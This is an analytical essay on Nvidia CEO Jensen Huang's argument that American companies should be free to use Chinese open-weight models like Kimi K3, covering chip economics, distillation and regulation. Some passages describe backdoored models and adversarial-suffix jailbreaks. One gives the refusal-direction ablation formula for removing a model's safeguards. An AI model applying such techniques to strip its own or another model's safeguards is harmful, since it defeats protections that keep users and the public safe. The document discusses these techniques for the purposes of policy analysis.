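Huang can fairly call it a "misconception" that a downloaded model sends data to Beijing. The word is too strong if he meant that no downloaded model could contain a backdoor, since researchers have repeatedly built models that do. A bank could sensibly use K3 to summarise public documents while a defence contractor keeps it away from weapons software, because both face the same small chance of a backdoor but the contractor would suffer far more harm from one.

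### American open-weight models

American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's GPT-oss, carry most of these risks too. Any model's files can include malware. Poisoned documents posted on the web could affect any developer that collects them. Agents built on American models can also be tricked, though CAISI found that the leading ones resisted better than DeepSeek's.

The person who last altered a model may matter more than the country it came from. In the SilentCall experiment, Alibaba's original models were clean, and researchers at the American company Armada added the backdoor. Somebody could do the same to GPT-oss and post it as an improved version. A firm might well be safer with Moonshot's official K3 than with an American model modified by an anonymous person.

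The main difference is political, because Beijing has more power over Moonshot than over OpenAI and has reasons to spy on American companies. That justifies testing Chinese models more carefully for sensitive work, but a rule that covered only Chinese models would not address malware from strangers or poisoned web pages.

Customers can't use Microsoft's scanner on closed models such as Claude or GPT, because it needs the weights, so they have to trust Anthropic or OpenAI to have checked. The developer can also change the model behind an API overnight, whereas a firm with its own copy of K3 can keep testing the same model for as long as it uses it.

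## Huang's argument for letting American companies use Chinese models

Huang's answer to the backdoor fear was only part of his case. He gave the interview in Fort Worth, Texas, on 21 July, at a plant where the Taiwanese company Wistron makes AI equipment for Nvidia, and Axios published it on 22 July. He argued that cheap Chinese models would be good for American business, including Nvidia, and would do no lasting harm to the American laboratories that wanted them restricted. Put as numbered steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

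1. Good open models increase the total use of AI.
2. More use means more demand for chips and data centres.
3. Open models won't destroy closed ones, because many customers will pay for convenience, reliability and better performance.
4. A world with many models is safer than one with a "single point of attack".
5. Governments should punish wrongdoing without banning models.
6. So American companies should be free to use Chinese models.

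Most of this argument would support American open-weight models just as well. Huang's case for Chinese models depends on their offering something the American ones don't, and in July they did. The only models ranked above K3 on Artificial Analysis' index were two closed ones, so a firm that limited itself to American open-weight models had to accept a weaker model.

### Whether cheaper AI sells more chips

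Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Huang as saying that more use of AI, wherever the AI comes from, will mean selling "a lot more NVIDIA computers". Good, cheap models almost certainly lead to some extra use. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for work that closed models had refused.

But some people are only switching from one model to another. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Huang said at the CES trade show early in the year that open models generated one in every four tokens. Nobody knows how many of those tokens people would otherwise have bought from OpenAI or Anthropic.

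Even if use grows, total spending on AI may fall. Suppose the price falls by a factor $k$ and use grows by a factor $m$. Then

$$\frac{\text{new spending}}{\text{old spending}} = \frac{m}{k}$$

so spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. A company that moves from Claude Fable 5, at $50 per million output tokens, to K3, at $15, gets a price about 3.3 times lower. It has to use more than 3.3 times as many tokens before its bill goes up.

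Nvidia sells chips, so its sales depend on how much computing the extra use requires. If each token needs $1/c$ as much chip time as before, demand for chip time changes by a factor of $m/c$. The table shows three outcomes for a company that used to generate 2 billion tokens a month on Fable 5 for $100,000. It assumes that K3 needs half as much chip time per token as Fable 5, which is a guess because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models.

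| Tokens per month on K3 | Monthly bill | Chip time compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | $30,000 | Half |
| 4 billion | $60,000 | The same |
| 10 billion | $150,000 | 2.5 times as much |

In the middle row, the company spends 40% less on AI, but the work needs as much chip time as before. This can happen because a developer may charge less by accepting a smaller profit margin, as well as by computing more efficiently. So Nvidia can do well from cheap models even when the companies that sell AI take in less money. Huang's claim about chips therefore requires less to be true than a claim that cheap models will be good for the whole industry.

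In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that efficiency can raise consumption, since better steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Huang's precedent is DeepSeek. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025 as investors worried that DeepSeek's cheap R1 model would reduce the need for chips. Huang told Axios that the market had misunderstood DeepSeek then and was misunderstanding Kimi now.

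Nvidia's sales support Huang's view of DeepSeek. Investors who sold in January 2025 because they expected chip demand to collapse were wrong. Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before that month's crash. It had almost tripled to $115.8 billion by the third quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models*.

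The growth doesn't prove that DeepSeek helped cause it. The big technology companies and closed laboratories were already planning to buy enormous numbers of chips, and they might have bought just as many if R1 had never existed. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, also says that demand still exceeds supply, EconoTimes reports. When a company can sell everything it makes, its revenue depends mainly on its output and prices, so extra demand from K3 users might only lengthen the wait for chips for now.

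The October quarter is also weak evidence about K3. It covers the first three months after Moonshot published the weights, but customers order chips well in advance. Coinbase's experience counts against Huang's argument. Its chief executive said open-weight models helped reduce its AI spending, so any growth in its use of AI was too small to offset the lower prices. New users elsewhere could make up the difference, as Huang expects, but he offered no figures.

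### Whether closed models can survive open ones

Huang told Axios that open models introduce more people to AI, and that many of those people will later pay for closed services. He thought there was "zero possibility" that China would drive American companies out of business.

The best evidence again comes from the period after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek initially charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. Customers didn't abandon the closed laboratories. Anthropic put its annualised revenue (recent sales multiplied up to a full year) at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave figures of $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025.

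Both companies grew this fast while a rival gave away its weights, which strongly supports Huang's third premise. But they also kept releasing better models during that time, so their growth suggests that customers will pay a lot for a model that is clearly ahead. The figures predate K3, which trailed Fable 5 by only three points on Artificial Analysis' index.

Convenience may be a weaker advantage for closed models than Huang suggests. Quiroz-Gutierrez explains that closed models suit companies that don't want to buy and maintain their own computers, which is true if the alternative is running K3 in-house. But a company can also buy access to K3 from an American host, much as it would buy access to Claude.

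A better reason to expect closed models to survive is that K3 isn't always much cheaper. On Artificial Analysis' tests it cost only about 10% less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, and few companies would rewrite their software to save that much. This supports Huang's third premise but weakens his first, because a model that saves people little money will not attract many new users on price.

A laboratory's revenue could also grow without leaving it enough profit to pay for its next model. In an example with invented costs, a laboratory spends $5 billion training a model and $10 on computing for every million tokens it sells. At a price of $50 per million, it earns $40 per million and recovers its training costs after selling 125 trillion tokens. If competition from K3 forces the price down to $15, it earns only $5 per million and needs to sell 1,000 trillion tokens, eight times as many.

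That would matter to Nvidia too, because it supplies both companies. If they could no longer afford to train models, Nvidia would have to replace their orders with orders from hosts and from firms running their own copies. So the second premise partly depends on the third. I think the evidence makes a sudden collapse of the American laboratories very unlikely, but "zero possibility" overstates the case.

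### The "single point of attack"

Huang warned that the world would be "much, much more vulnerable" if everything depended on one model. Three days later, Nvidia backed an open letter that made a similar point more carefully, saying that a few closed models create "a small number of single points of failure", according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI*.

If the US banned Chinese models, American companies could still choose between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and between several American open-weight models, including Nvidia's own Nemotron family. But they would have fewer choices, and the developers of the closed models would not let them keep a copy of the model.

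A firm benefits from keeping its own copy of a model's weights because a government can't interrupt its use of them by restricting exports. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang argues American companies should be allowed to use Chinese AI* reports that in June the US government restricted exports of Claude Mythos and Fable 5 over security fears. Access returned only after Anthropic added a filter to stop the models from finding software vulnerabilities.

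Variety helps against attacks only if the models have different weaknesses. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues built strings of text that defeated the safeguards of small open models, then tried them on closed ones. The strings often worked on GPT-3.5 but hardly ever on Claude 2. So having several suppliers can protect people, but not reliably. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers, the two models may share more weaknesses than one would expect of models from different companies.

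#### Removing safeguards

The strongest objection to Huang's claim that openness makes AI more secure is that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. Andy Arditi and colleagues described a cheap way to do it in 2024. They gave a model harmful and harmless requests, recorded its internal activity for each, and took the difference between the two averages. This gave them a direction, $\hat r$, that the model relied on when it refused. They then edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce activity in that direction:

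$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

Here $W$ is any block of weights that adds to the model's internal activity, and $W'$ is the edited version. The method needs no further training. After the edit, 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters mostly stopped refusing harmful requests and kept nearly all their other skills.

K3 is far larger, so editing it takes expensive hardware. But one person can do the work and post the result for everybody else.

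A developer also can't recall an open model after releasing it. Moonshot can publish a safer version of K3, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. If Anthropic finds that criminals are misusing Claude, it can close their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. Senator Mark Warner, a member of the intelligence committee, said of the spread of open models that he was "not sure this is a genie we can put back in the bottle", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026).

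Huang told Axios that companies should harden powerful models through testing and rapid fixes instead of restricting access at the start. That works for a closed service, because the developer can apply a fix for every customer at once. It fits badly with published weights, because each user decides whether to install a fix, and attackers won't install it.

Huang also wanted Anthropic to offer Mythos, its restricted model for cybersecurity work, to "everyone", partly because open models were available anyway. But K3 did far worse than the best American models in the British and American governments' hacking tests, so withholding those models still denied attackers hacking capabilities that K3 lacked.

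However, none of this is a good reason to stop an American retailer from using K3. The objection is to publishing powerful models, which is a decision for developers and the governments that regulate them. It doesn't undermine Huang's conclusion about using published models, though his broader claim that openness makes the world safer is much less certain.

### Punishing the developer but not the model

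Huang accepted that companies should face consequences for breaking contracts or violating privacy. The open letter likewise asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of sweeping restrictions, CTech reports.

The principle is attractive because a ban mostly hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as a hospital that runs K3 but had no part in opening false accounts with Anthropic. But the targeted penalties have to work, and ordinary lawsuits against a company in Beijing probably won't. If Moonshot thinks it has a one-in-twenty chance of having to pay a $100 million judgment, the threat deters it about as much as a certain $5 million penalty.

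Officials could reply that free access to the model is part of Moonshot's reward for misconduct. American use builds the company's reputation, and large American hosts may pay it fees. A government could cut off the fees by sanctioning Moonshot while still letting Americans use K3's weights for free. That would be harsher than Huang's remedy but consistent with his principle.

Cutting off Moonshot's chips would fit the principle even better. It would hurt the developer, which says it needs overseas computers to maintain its pace of releases, without restricting American users. It would also cost Nvidia sales. Huang spent the year before the K3 launch pressing the Trump administration to relax limits on selling chips to China, according to The Star's *Nvidia’s Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* (2026), and in December 2025 Trump agreed to allow some exports. By December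 2026, Huang accepted the need to combat smuggling and to have strong licensing rules for advanced chips, according to the summary of his testimony in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

### Nvidia's interest in the answer

Nvidia gains when more people use AI, and it may gain more from open-weight models than from closed ones. Anthropic runs Claude partly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, AI chips that those companies design themselves. Tom's Hardware points out that the companies and smaller clouds that run open-weight models have no such chips of their own. A customer who moves from Claude to K3 may therefore move work from Google's or Amazon's chips to Nvidia's.

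Nvidia also wants developers everywhere to build for its hardware. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about Nvidia's work with DeepSeek. His letter quotes Nvidia's explanation that the relationship was meant "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). In such a flywheel, good models that run well on Nvidia chips attract customers, and those customers give developers a reason to build more such models.

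Some of Nvidia's commercial interests conflict with Huang's argument. Nvidia is a major supplier to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* notes, and Huang was contradicting both companies. Nvidia's own open models also compete with K3 for American users.

#### The chips Moonshot allegedly used

Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Stan quotes him. The allegation gave Nvidia a more awkward connection to K3. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and a spokesperson for the Commerce Department's export-control office told Axios that the office was investigating possible violations involving Blackwell chips.

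One part of the allegation, shipping GB300 servers to a Chinese company without a licence, would break American export rules. The other, renting time on chips in a Thai data centre, may have been legal in July because Commerce's rule on such access did not take effect until November. Kratsios published no evidence for either part and did not accuse Nvidia of knowing about the alleged conduct.

It is much easier to believe that Moonshot used Nvidia chips of some kind. Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, says the leading Chinese models rely on American chips, whether smuggled, rented abroad or bought legally. That is more plausible than his claim, quoted in The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026), that no Chinese AI model has ever been trained on Chinese chips. The broader claim goes too far, since Huawei described in 2025 a 135-billion-parameter model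 trained on its own chips. If the leading models do rely on American chips, Nvidia can earn money both when a Chinese laboratory trains a model and when an American company runs it.

#### What an interest does to an argument

Huang's financial interest doesn't make any of his premises false. Anyone can test them by checking Nvidia's revenue, comparing prices and working out when cheaper AI raises spending. The same reasoning applies to AI companies that raise safety fears. Huang suggested to Axios that some of them do so because they want regulations "to their advantage", which may be true but doesn't show that the fears are unfounded.

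Huang's financial interest matters when he asks people to take his word for something. Suppose a buyer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An executive who profits from its use would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe, and 80% of the time if it weren't. The executive's assurance should raise the buyer's estimate that the model is safe only from 50% to 54%. If an independent tester passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, a pass should raise that estimate from 50% to 82%.

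Huang's statements about chip smuggling are also a reason for caution. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony of December 2026, he described new technology for detecting smuggling and wrote that no company could stop it alone. He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China.

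The House Select Committee on the CCP says Huang testified on 1 December that he knew nothing of China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency, or of the laws that can compel Chinese citizens to help it. The committee's chairmen, who are hostile to Huang, chose the excerpts. But if their summary is fair, his July assurance about backdoors has some weight as an engineer's account of how downloaded software works, but very little as a judgment of what Beijing might make Moonshot do.

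### What Huang told Congress

On 28 July, the day after Moonshot published K3's weights, Huang went to Washington to calm officials' worries about open models and Chinese competition, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026). The Straits Times reported that he met Senators Warner and Adam Schiff, both Democrats, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

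Huang had already changed his emphasis. He had praised Chinese models by name a week earlier, but now he told reporters that American industry needed open weights for security and safety, a claim few people in Washington would dispute. Warner called the argument compelling. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Huang still hadn't agreed to testify in public before the Banking Committee, as she had invited him to do in June.

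He did testify in December.

In the private House session on 1 December, Huang said Americans should be able to use both open and closed models if the models have been rigorously evaluated, have appropriate safety protections, and comply with American law and national security requirements, EconoTimes reports. In July he had answered "absolutely" on Chinese models, without those conditions.

The conditions could have a large effect, depending on who applies them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the government tests, so a strict evaluator might reject it, while a lenient one might accept it for any firm that added its own guardrails. If complying with "national security requirements" includes obeying a future ban on Chinese models, Huang's position would be compatible with the policy he opposed in July.

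Huang's written statement for the Senate hearing on 3 December went further in the same direction. In it he called open models important to "America's freedom to innovate" and useful to researchers who want to make AI safer, but he did not argue for using Chinese ones. He acknowledged a debate over China and open models, and said Nvidia would "comply fully" with whatever the government decided. He also wrote that America "must win the global AI competition", though in July he had dismissed the idea of an AI race "with an endpoint".

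The change is partly one of tone, since Huang had also said in April that he wanted the United States to win. The senators had also called him to discuss smuggled chips rather than Chinese models. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Tim Scott, says the race with China is not "some esoteric debate about open or closed systems", and Warren accuses Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. Huang had little to gain from praising Kimi in that setting. His written statement does not withdraw what he said in Fort Worth, but it gives Congress no reason to think he would fight a ban.

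## How the US technology industry divided

Huang was cautious in December, but in July he rallied much of the American technology industry in defence of open models. On 24 July he used his first post on X to share an open letter (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the letter's text and its 25 original signatories. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter.

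News reports mostly described a fight between these companies and the two leading closed laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI signed the letter within days, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he opposed a ban too. The dispute makes more sense as three separate questions:

1. Should the government punish covert distillation?
2. Should it restrict Chinese models in the United States?
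3. Should it restrict powerful open-weight models, whoever makes them?

| | Covert distillation | Chinese models in the US | Powerful open weights from anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter's signatories | Targeted rules against unlawful copying | Not mentioned | No "premature restrictions" |
| OpenAI | Wants it stopped | In 2025, suggested banning risky ones from some data centres | Federal testing, without a power to block releases |
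| Anthropic | Wants a government crackdown | No ban on business use | Mandatory testing, with a power to block models that fail |

### What the letter defends

According to Lichtenberg, the signatories make three main claims: open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, stop a few firms from controlling the technology, and improve security because more people can look for flaws. The signatories also argue that customers who hold the weights keep control of their own data and don't get locked into one supplier.

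They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer can't control a model after releasing it, and modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

The letter warns policymakers not to confuse distillation, a common way of improving models, with misappropriation. It accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but doesn't say which efforts are unlawful. American law gives no clear answer either, so a company that distils Claude through a single, honestly registered account and a company that considers this theft could both sign the letter.

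The letter never mentions China, so it answers the third question but leaves the second open. A company could sign it and still support a ban on Kimi K3. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) and other news reports nevertheless treated the letter as a defence of Chinese models.

A different letter addressed the second question. Nearly 200 companies in the newly formed Little Tech Association, including the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to President Trump and other officials the same week. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Some later accounts seem to mix up the two letters. Just Security, for example, quotes the industry's letter as asking for "continued access" to open models with "proportionate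 safeguards", but those words aren't in the letter Huang shared.

### Who signed

Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, so Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* is not quite right in saying that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Microsoft also hosts open-weight models, so it earns money whichever kind its customers choose.

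On 28 July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the broader case that widely available "personal superintelligence" would protect against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz has invested in two other original signatories, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and in Anysphere, which built a Cursor product on a Moonshot model.

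The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reports that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was not on the first list, but that Musk reposted Huang's message and wrote, "This has my full support. Jensen is right." SpaceX signed later. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute had told a House committee that xAI and Google, like Anthropic, had accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Musk's support for open weights is consistent with his company's objection to covert copying.

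David Sacks, the outside White House adviser, went further than the letter. On 19 July he wrote on X that the leading closed laboratories, "already a duopoly" in revenue, wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition" (Axios).

Companies that build on other companies' models openly cited price. Michele Catasta, president of the coding platform Replit, told Forlini that a ban would set "an awful precedent" and that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Replit had tested K3, and Catasta called it "pretty exceptional" at design. Coinbase, which runs Kimi models and says open-weight models have cut its AI bill, signed after the first day.

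### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI came closest to proposing a ban on Chinese models in March 2025, long before K3. In a submission to the White House, its head of global affairs called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and saw "significant risk" in using its models for critical infrastructure (Lehane, 2025). Lehane also suggested security rules for data centres in friendly countries, which could include a ban on Chinese equipment and on "models that violate user privacy and create security risks".

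It isn't clear whether he meant all Chinese models or only those with these faults. Either way, he was writing about data centres that hold American technology. Stopping an American retailer from running DeepSeek on its own machines would go much further. In the same document he called open versus closed models "a false choice" and said the country needed both.

OpenAI's more recent proposals are mostly about testing. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, calls for a national framework that draws on state safety laws and for a stronger CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator OpenAI proposes couldn't block a release.

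After K3 came out, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI hasn't explained how open models would fit into such a framework. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026), however, reports that one OpenAI executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology.

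OpenAI has also sent mixed messages about distillation. In February it complained to Congress about DeepSeek. But when reporters asked Greg Brockman in July whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, he called it "definitely a technical issue" (Axios), which implies that OpenAI's own engineers should be the first to try to prevent it.

### What Anthropic asked for

Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He also rejected the narrower idea of stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones, arguing that this would do nothing about misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

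Amodei wanted the government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the letter that legal and commercial measures against distillation should be targeted.

Anthropic had made similar requests to Congress. In its June letter accusing Alibaba of distilling Claude, it asked for limits on China's access to American computing power, according to RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026). It also asked for clearer antitrust rules so that American laboratories could share information about distillers.

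Anthropic gave the strictest answer to the third question. The Institute for Security and Technology describes Anthropic's proposed testing regime, also from June, as modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The government could block a model that failed the tests, or reverse its release. If the weights had been published, a reversal could stop hosts from offering the model but couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

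Just Security suspects that Anthropic wants to use distillation claims to get Chinese models banned indirectly. Amodei's post doesn't propose that, but he calls for unspecified "policy interventions" against distillers. Treasury sanctions on Moonshot could count as one.

### Whether the laboratories lobbied for a ban

According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* describes a shared agenda of raising alarms about Chinese open models and trying to ensure that competitors such as Meta and SpaceX's AI division also had to submit models for government review.

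Neither report goes as far as saying the laboratories asked for a ban. That claim seems to rest mainly on an anonymous Axios source who described repeated approaches from leading laboratories or their allies. Others strengthened the claim as they repeated it. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026) says the administration is weighing a ban "at the request of American frontier labs", and attributes this to Axios.

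Brockman told Axios that he had taken no part in talks with officials about a ban on Chinese open models. This does not rule out that OpenAI's lobbyists discussed a ban without him, or that he discussed milder restrictions. Amodei's denial covers all of Anthropic but is about open-weight models as a category, so it would still be true if the company had asked for penalties on particular Chinese developers.

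There is good evidence that both companies warned officials about Chinese models and wanted the government to act against distillation. There is little evidence that either asked for a ban on American use of K3, and Amodei has argued publicly against such a ban.

### Their reasons

The simplest complaint about distillation is that the distiller benefits from somebody else's investment. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on a model that earns an extra $200 million a month until a rival matches it. A 12-month lead brings in $2.4 billion. If rivals train on the model's answers and catch up in four months, the laboratory gets only $800 million and loses money on the model. It then has less reason to build the next one, which would eventually hurt the distillers too.

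The strength of this argument depends on how much time distillation saves. Just Security quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Claude Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher model for K3, given the timing. If he is right, the argument may hold for other models but doesn't explain K3.

Amodei worries most that the American lead will shrink. He argues that China has too few advanced chips to train models as powerful as the best American ones from scratch, but that distillation takes much less computing. He thinks distillation can't put China ahead but can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, which would partly undo the chip controls. He fears that an authoritarian government could use such models for military superiority or repression. He notes that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services, and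 a ban on K3 in American offices would not prevent that.

His other worry is misuse, which a developer can't monitor once people run its model on their own machines.

Amodei disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. A capable model might let an attacker quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The signatories have a better case on computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days. Hugging Face, for example, used an open model to investigate a real attack. Each side could be right about the danger it has in mind. Amodei wants models tested before release rather than assumed to be safe or dangerous.

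### The charge of seeking protection

Critics see this as regulatory capture, and the commercial motive is obvious. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public, and K3 makes investors wonder how long the two companies can keep charging high prices. The Decoder reports that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

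Amodei concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but writes that this "has never been my goal". He says the tests he wants would also apply to closed models, and would exempt less capable models made by startups and universities.

That is a fair answer for small developers, but not for a cheaper rival that has caught up, because its model would be powerful enough to need testing. The cost would also weigh more heavily on smaller firms. If testing cost $10 million, that would be less than 0.1% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February, but 10% of the revenue of a firm that takes in $100 million. Many sensible safety rules have this effect, so it doesn't prove a bad motive, but it is a reason for the government to pay for the tests.

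The attempt to bring Meta and SpaceX under government review is easier to defend. According to The Information, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed a review based on a model's abilities, which would apply to their own models first. Some rivals wanted the government to concentrate on Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have served those rivals' interests as much as the broader review would have served Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

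Anthropic's request about antitrust law deserves more suspicion. Shared records would help laboratories recognise a distiller who moves from Claude to GPT under a new name, but they could also help the biggest companies shut out a legitimate startup that competes with them. Congress could reduce that risk by letting companies share only evidence of false accounts and similar evasion.

### Two proposals for testing

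In August, Just Security published two proposals that fell between banning Chinese models and doing nothing. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that the US government test all highly capable models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Models that passed could enter the American market wherever they came from, and the government could withdraw them if later tests found a flaw. China already requires developers to get approval before offering models to its public, though it screens them for political content.

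*Test, Standardize, Restrict* is tougher on China. CAISI would test Chinese models regularly and publish the results, on a budget of about $60 million a year. The government would use the results to write standards for cloud companies and software vendors. These standards would cover backdoors, weak safeguards and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". The Commerce Department could then restrict particular models, developers or uses. On current evidence, no Chinese model would come close to meeting the standards, according to the article.

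If a model passes a test in July, and in August a user removes its safeguards and posts the new version online, the July result doesn't show how the new version behaves. Under the first proposal, the government could withdraw the original model from the market, but this would punish firms that never altered it. It also wouldn't delete the August version because, as the second article acknowledges, nobody can recall weights from other people's machines.

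If the government required a new test for every modified version, it would have a very large number of models to test. Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had already made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family. CAISI once tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. At that pace, a single team would need about 1,900 years to test the Qwen versions alone, and most of them would be harmless.

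The testers would do better to make the August changes themselves in July. They would remove the safeguards, train the model further on dangerous tasks and measure what it could then do. OpenAI ran a similar test in 2025 before it published GPT-oss, training versions to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking. It concluded that they still fell short of its threshold for high risk. If a model passes such a test, a user who removes its safeguards in August gains little. Better training methods could make it more dangerous later, so the government would have to repeat the test.

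This approach is harder on open-weight models. A closed model with the same dangerous skills might pass because its developer can keep filters in place and close accounts. That difference in risk is real, though open-weight developers may call the approach unfair. K3 could still pass if the threshold were high enough, because its hacking skills were well behind those of the best American models.

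The second proposal deals better with companies that sell access to the August version, such as cloud companies, because its standards would require them to check what they offer. Neither proposal would stop a criminal who ran the model privately.

The second proposal could also wrongly restrict a model that a user has improved. For example, if Commerce restricted everything derived from DeepSeek's models, it would ban Perplexity's less censored version of R1 along with the original. Commerce could avoid this by judging versions separately on their own results, but only for the few that big companies want to offer.

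### Where the disagreements follow money

The industry is dividing "along economic lines", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Economic interests explain much of the argument over Chinese models. Replit and Coinbase save money by using them, and Nvidia sells chips to run them.

It explains the closed laboratories less well. Google and OpenAI both signed the letter, but they risked little by doing so because the letter doesn't mention China. Amodei gave up more by arguing against a ban that would have removed a competitor. Forlini suggests that OpenAI had its own reason to dislike a ban, since the administration had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June. A government used to choosing which models Americans may use could force GPT off the market too.

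OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about how strictly to regulate powerful models, although both make their money from closed ones. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions, Axios reports.

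Some people took positions that could cost them money. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it begins to escape human control. Willison lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Many signatories presumably own shares in their employers, and a slowdown would hurt the value of those shares.

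Others in the debate have little commercial interest in the outcome. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones.

The companies disagree least about distillation. Amodei and the signatories both want targeted measures against it, and several signatories have complained about Chinese distillation. They may disagree about how to define "unlawful" distillation. A startup that trains small models on the answers of a larger company's model will want the definition to cover little more than fraud, while the company that sells those answers will want it to include any breach of its terms.

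## What the United States and China did after the threat

As of 5 December 2026, Bessent did not appear to have carried out his threat. The Treasury had not publicly sanctioned any Chinese model developer over distillation, and the Commerce Department had not announced that it was adding one to the Entity List for that reason.

By then the United States had sanctioned some Chinese AI companies or restricted exports to them for other reasons. Z.ai had been on the Entity List since January 2025. In October the State Department sanctioned five companies over secrets stolen from Google. In November Commerce listed a firm because it might divert chips. The firm is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, one of the six developers accused in the September advisory.

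| Date (2026) | Measure | What it acts on | Stated concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Voluntary testing framework | Developers of new closed models, mostly American | Security before release |
| 19 October | Sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and linked entities | An AI startup and its backers | Theft of Google's trade secrets |
| 20 October | Order against DeepSeek products | Users, but only federal civilian agencies | Surveillance and data security |
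| 19 November | Rule on remote access to chips | Computing supply | Chinese firms getting round chip controls |
| 25 November | Entity List entries for Megaspeed and six others | Computing supply | Risk of chip diversion |

### The August framework

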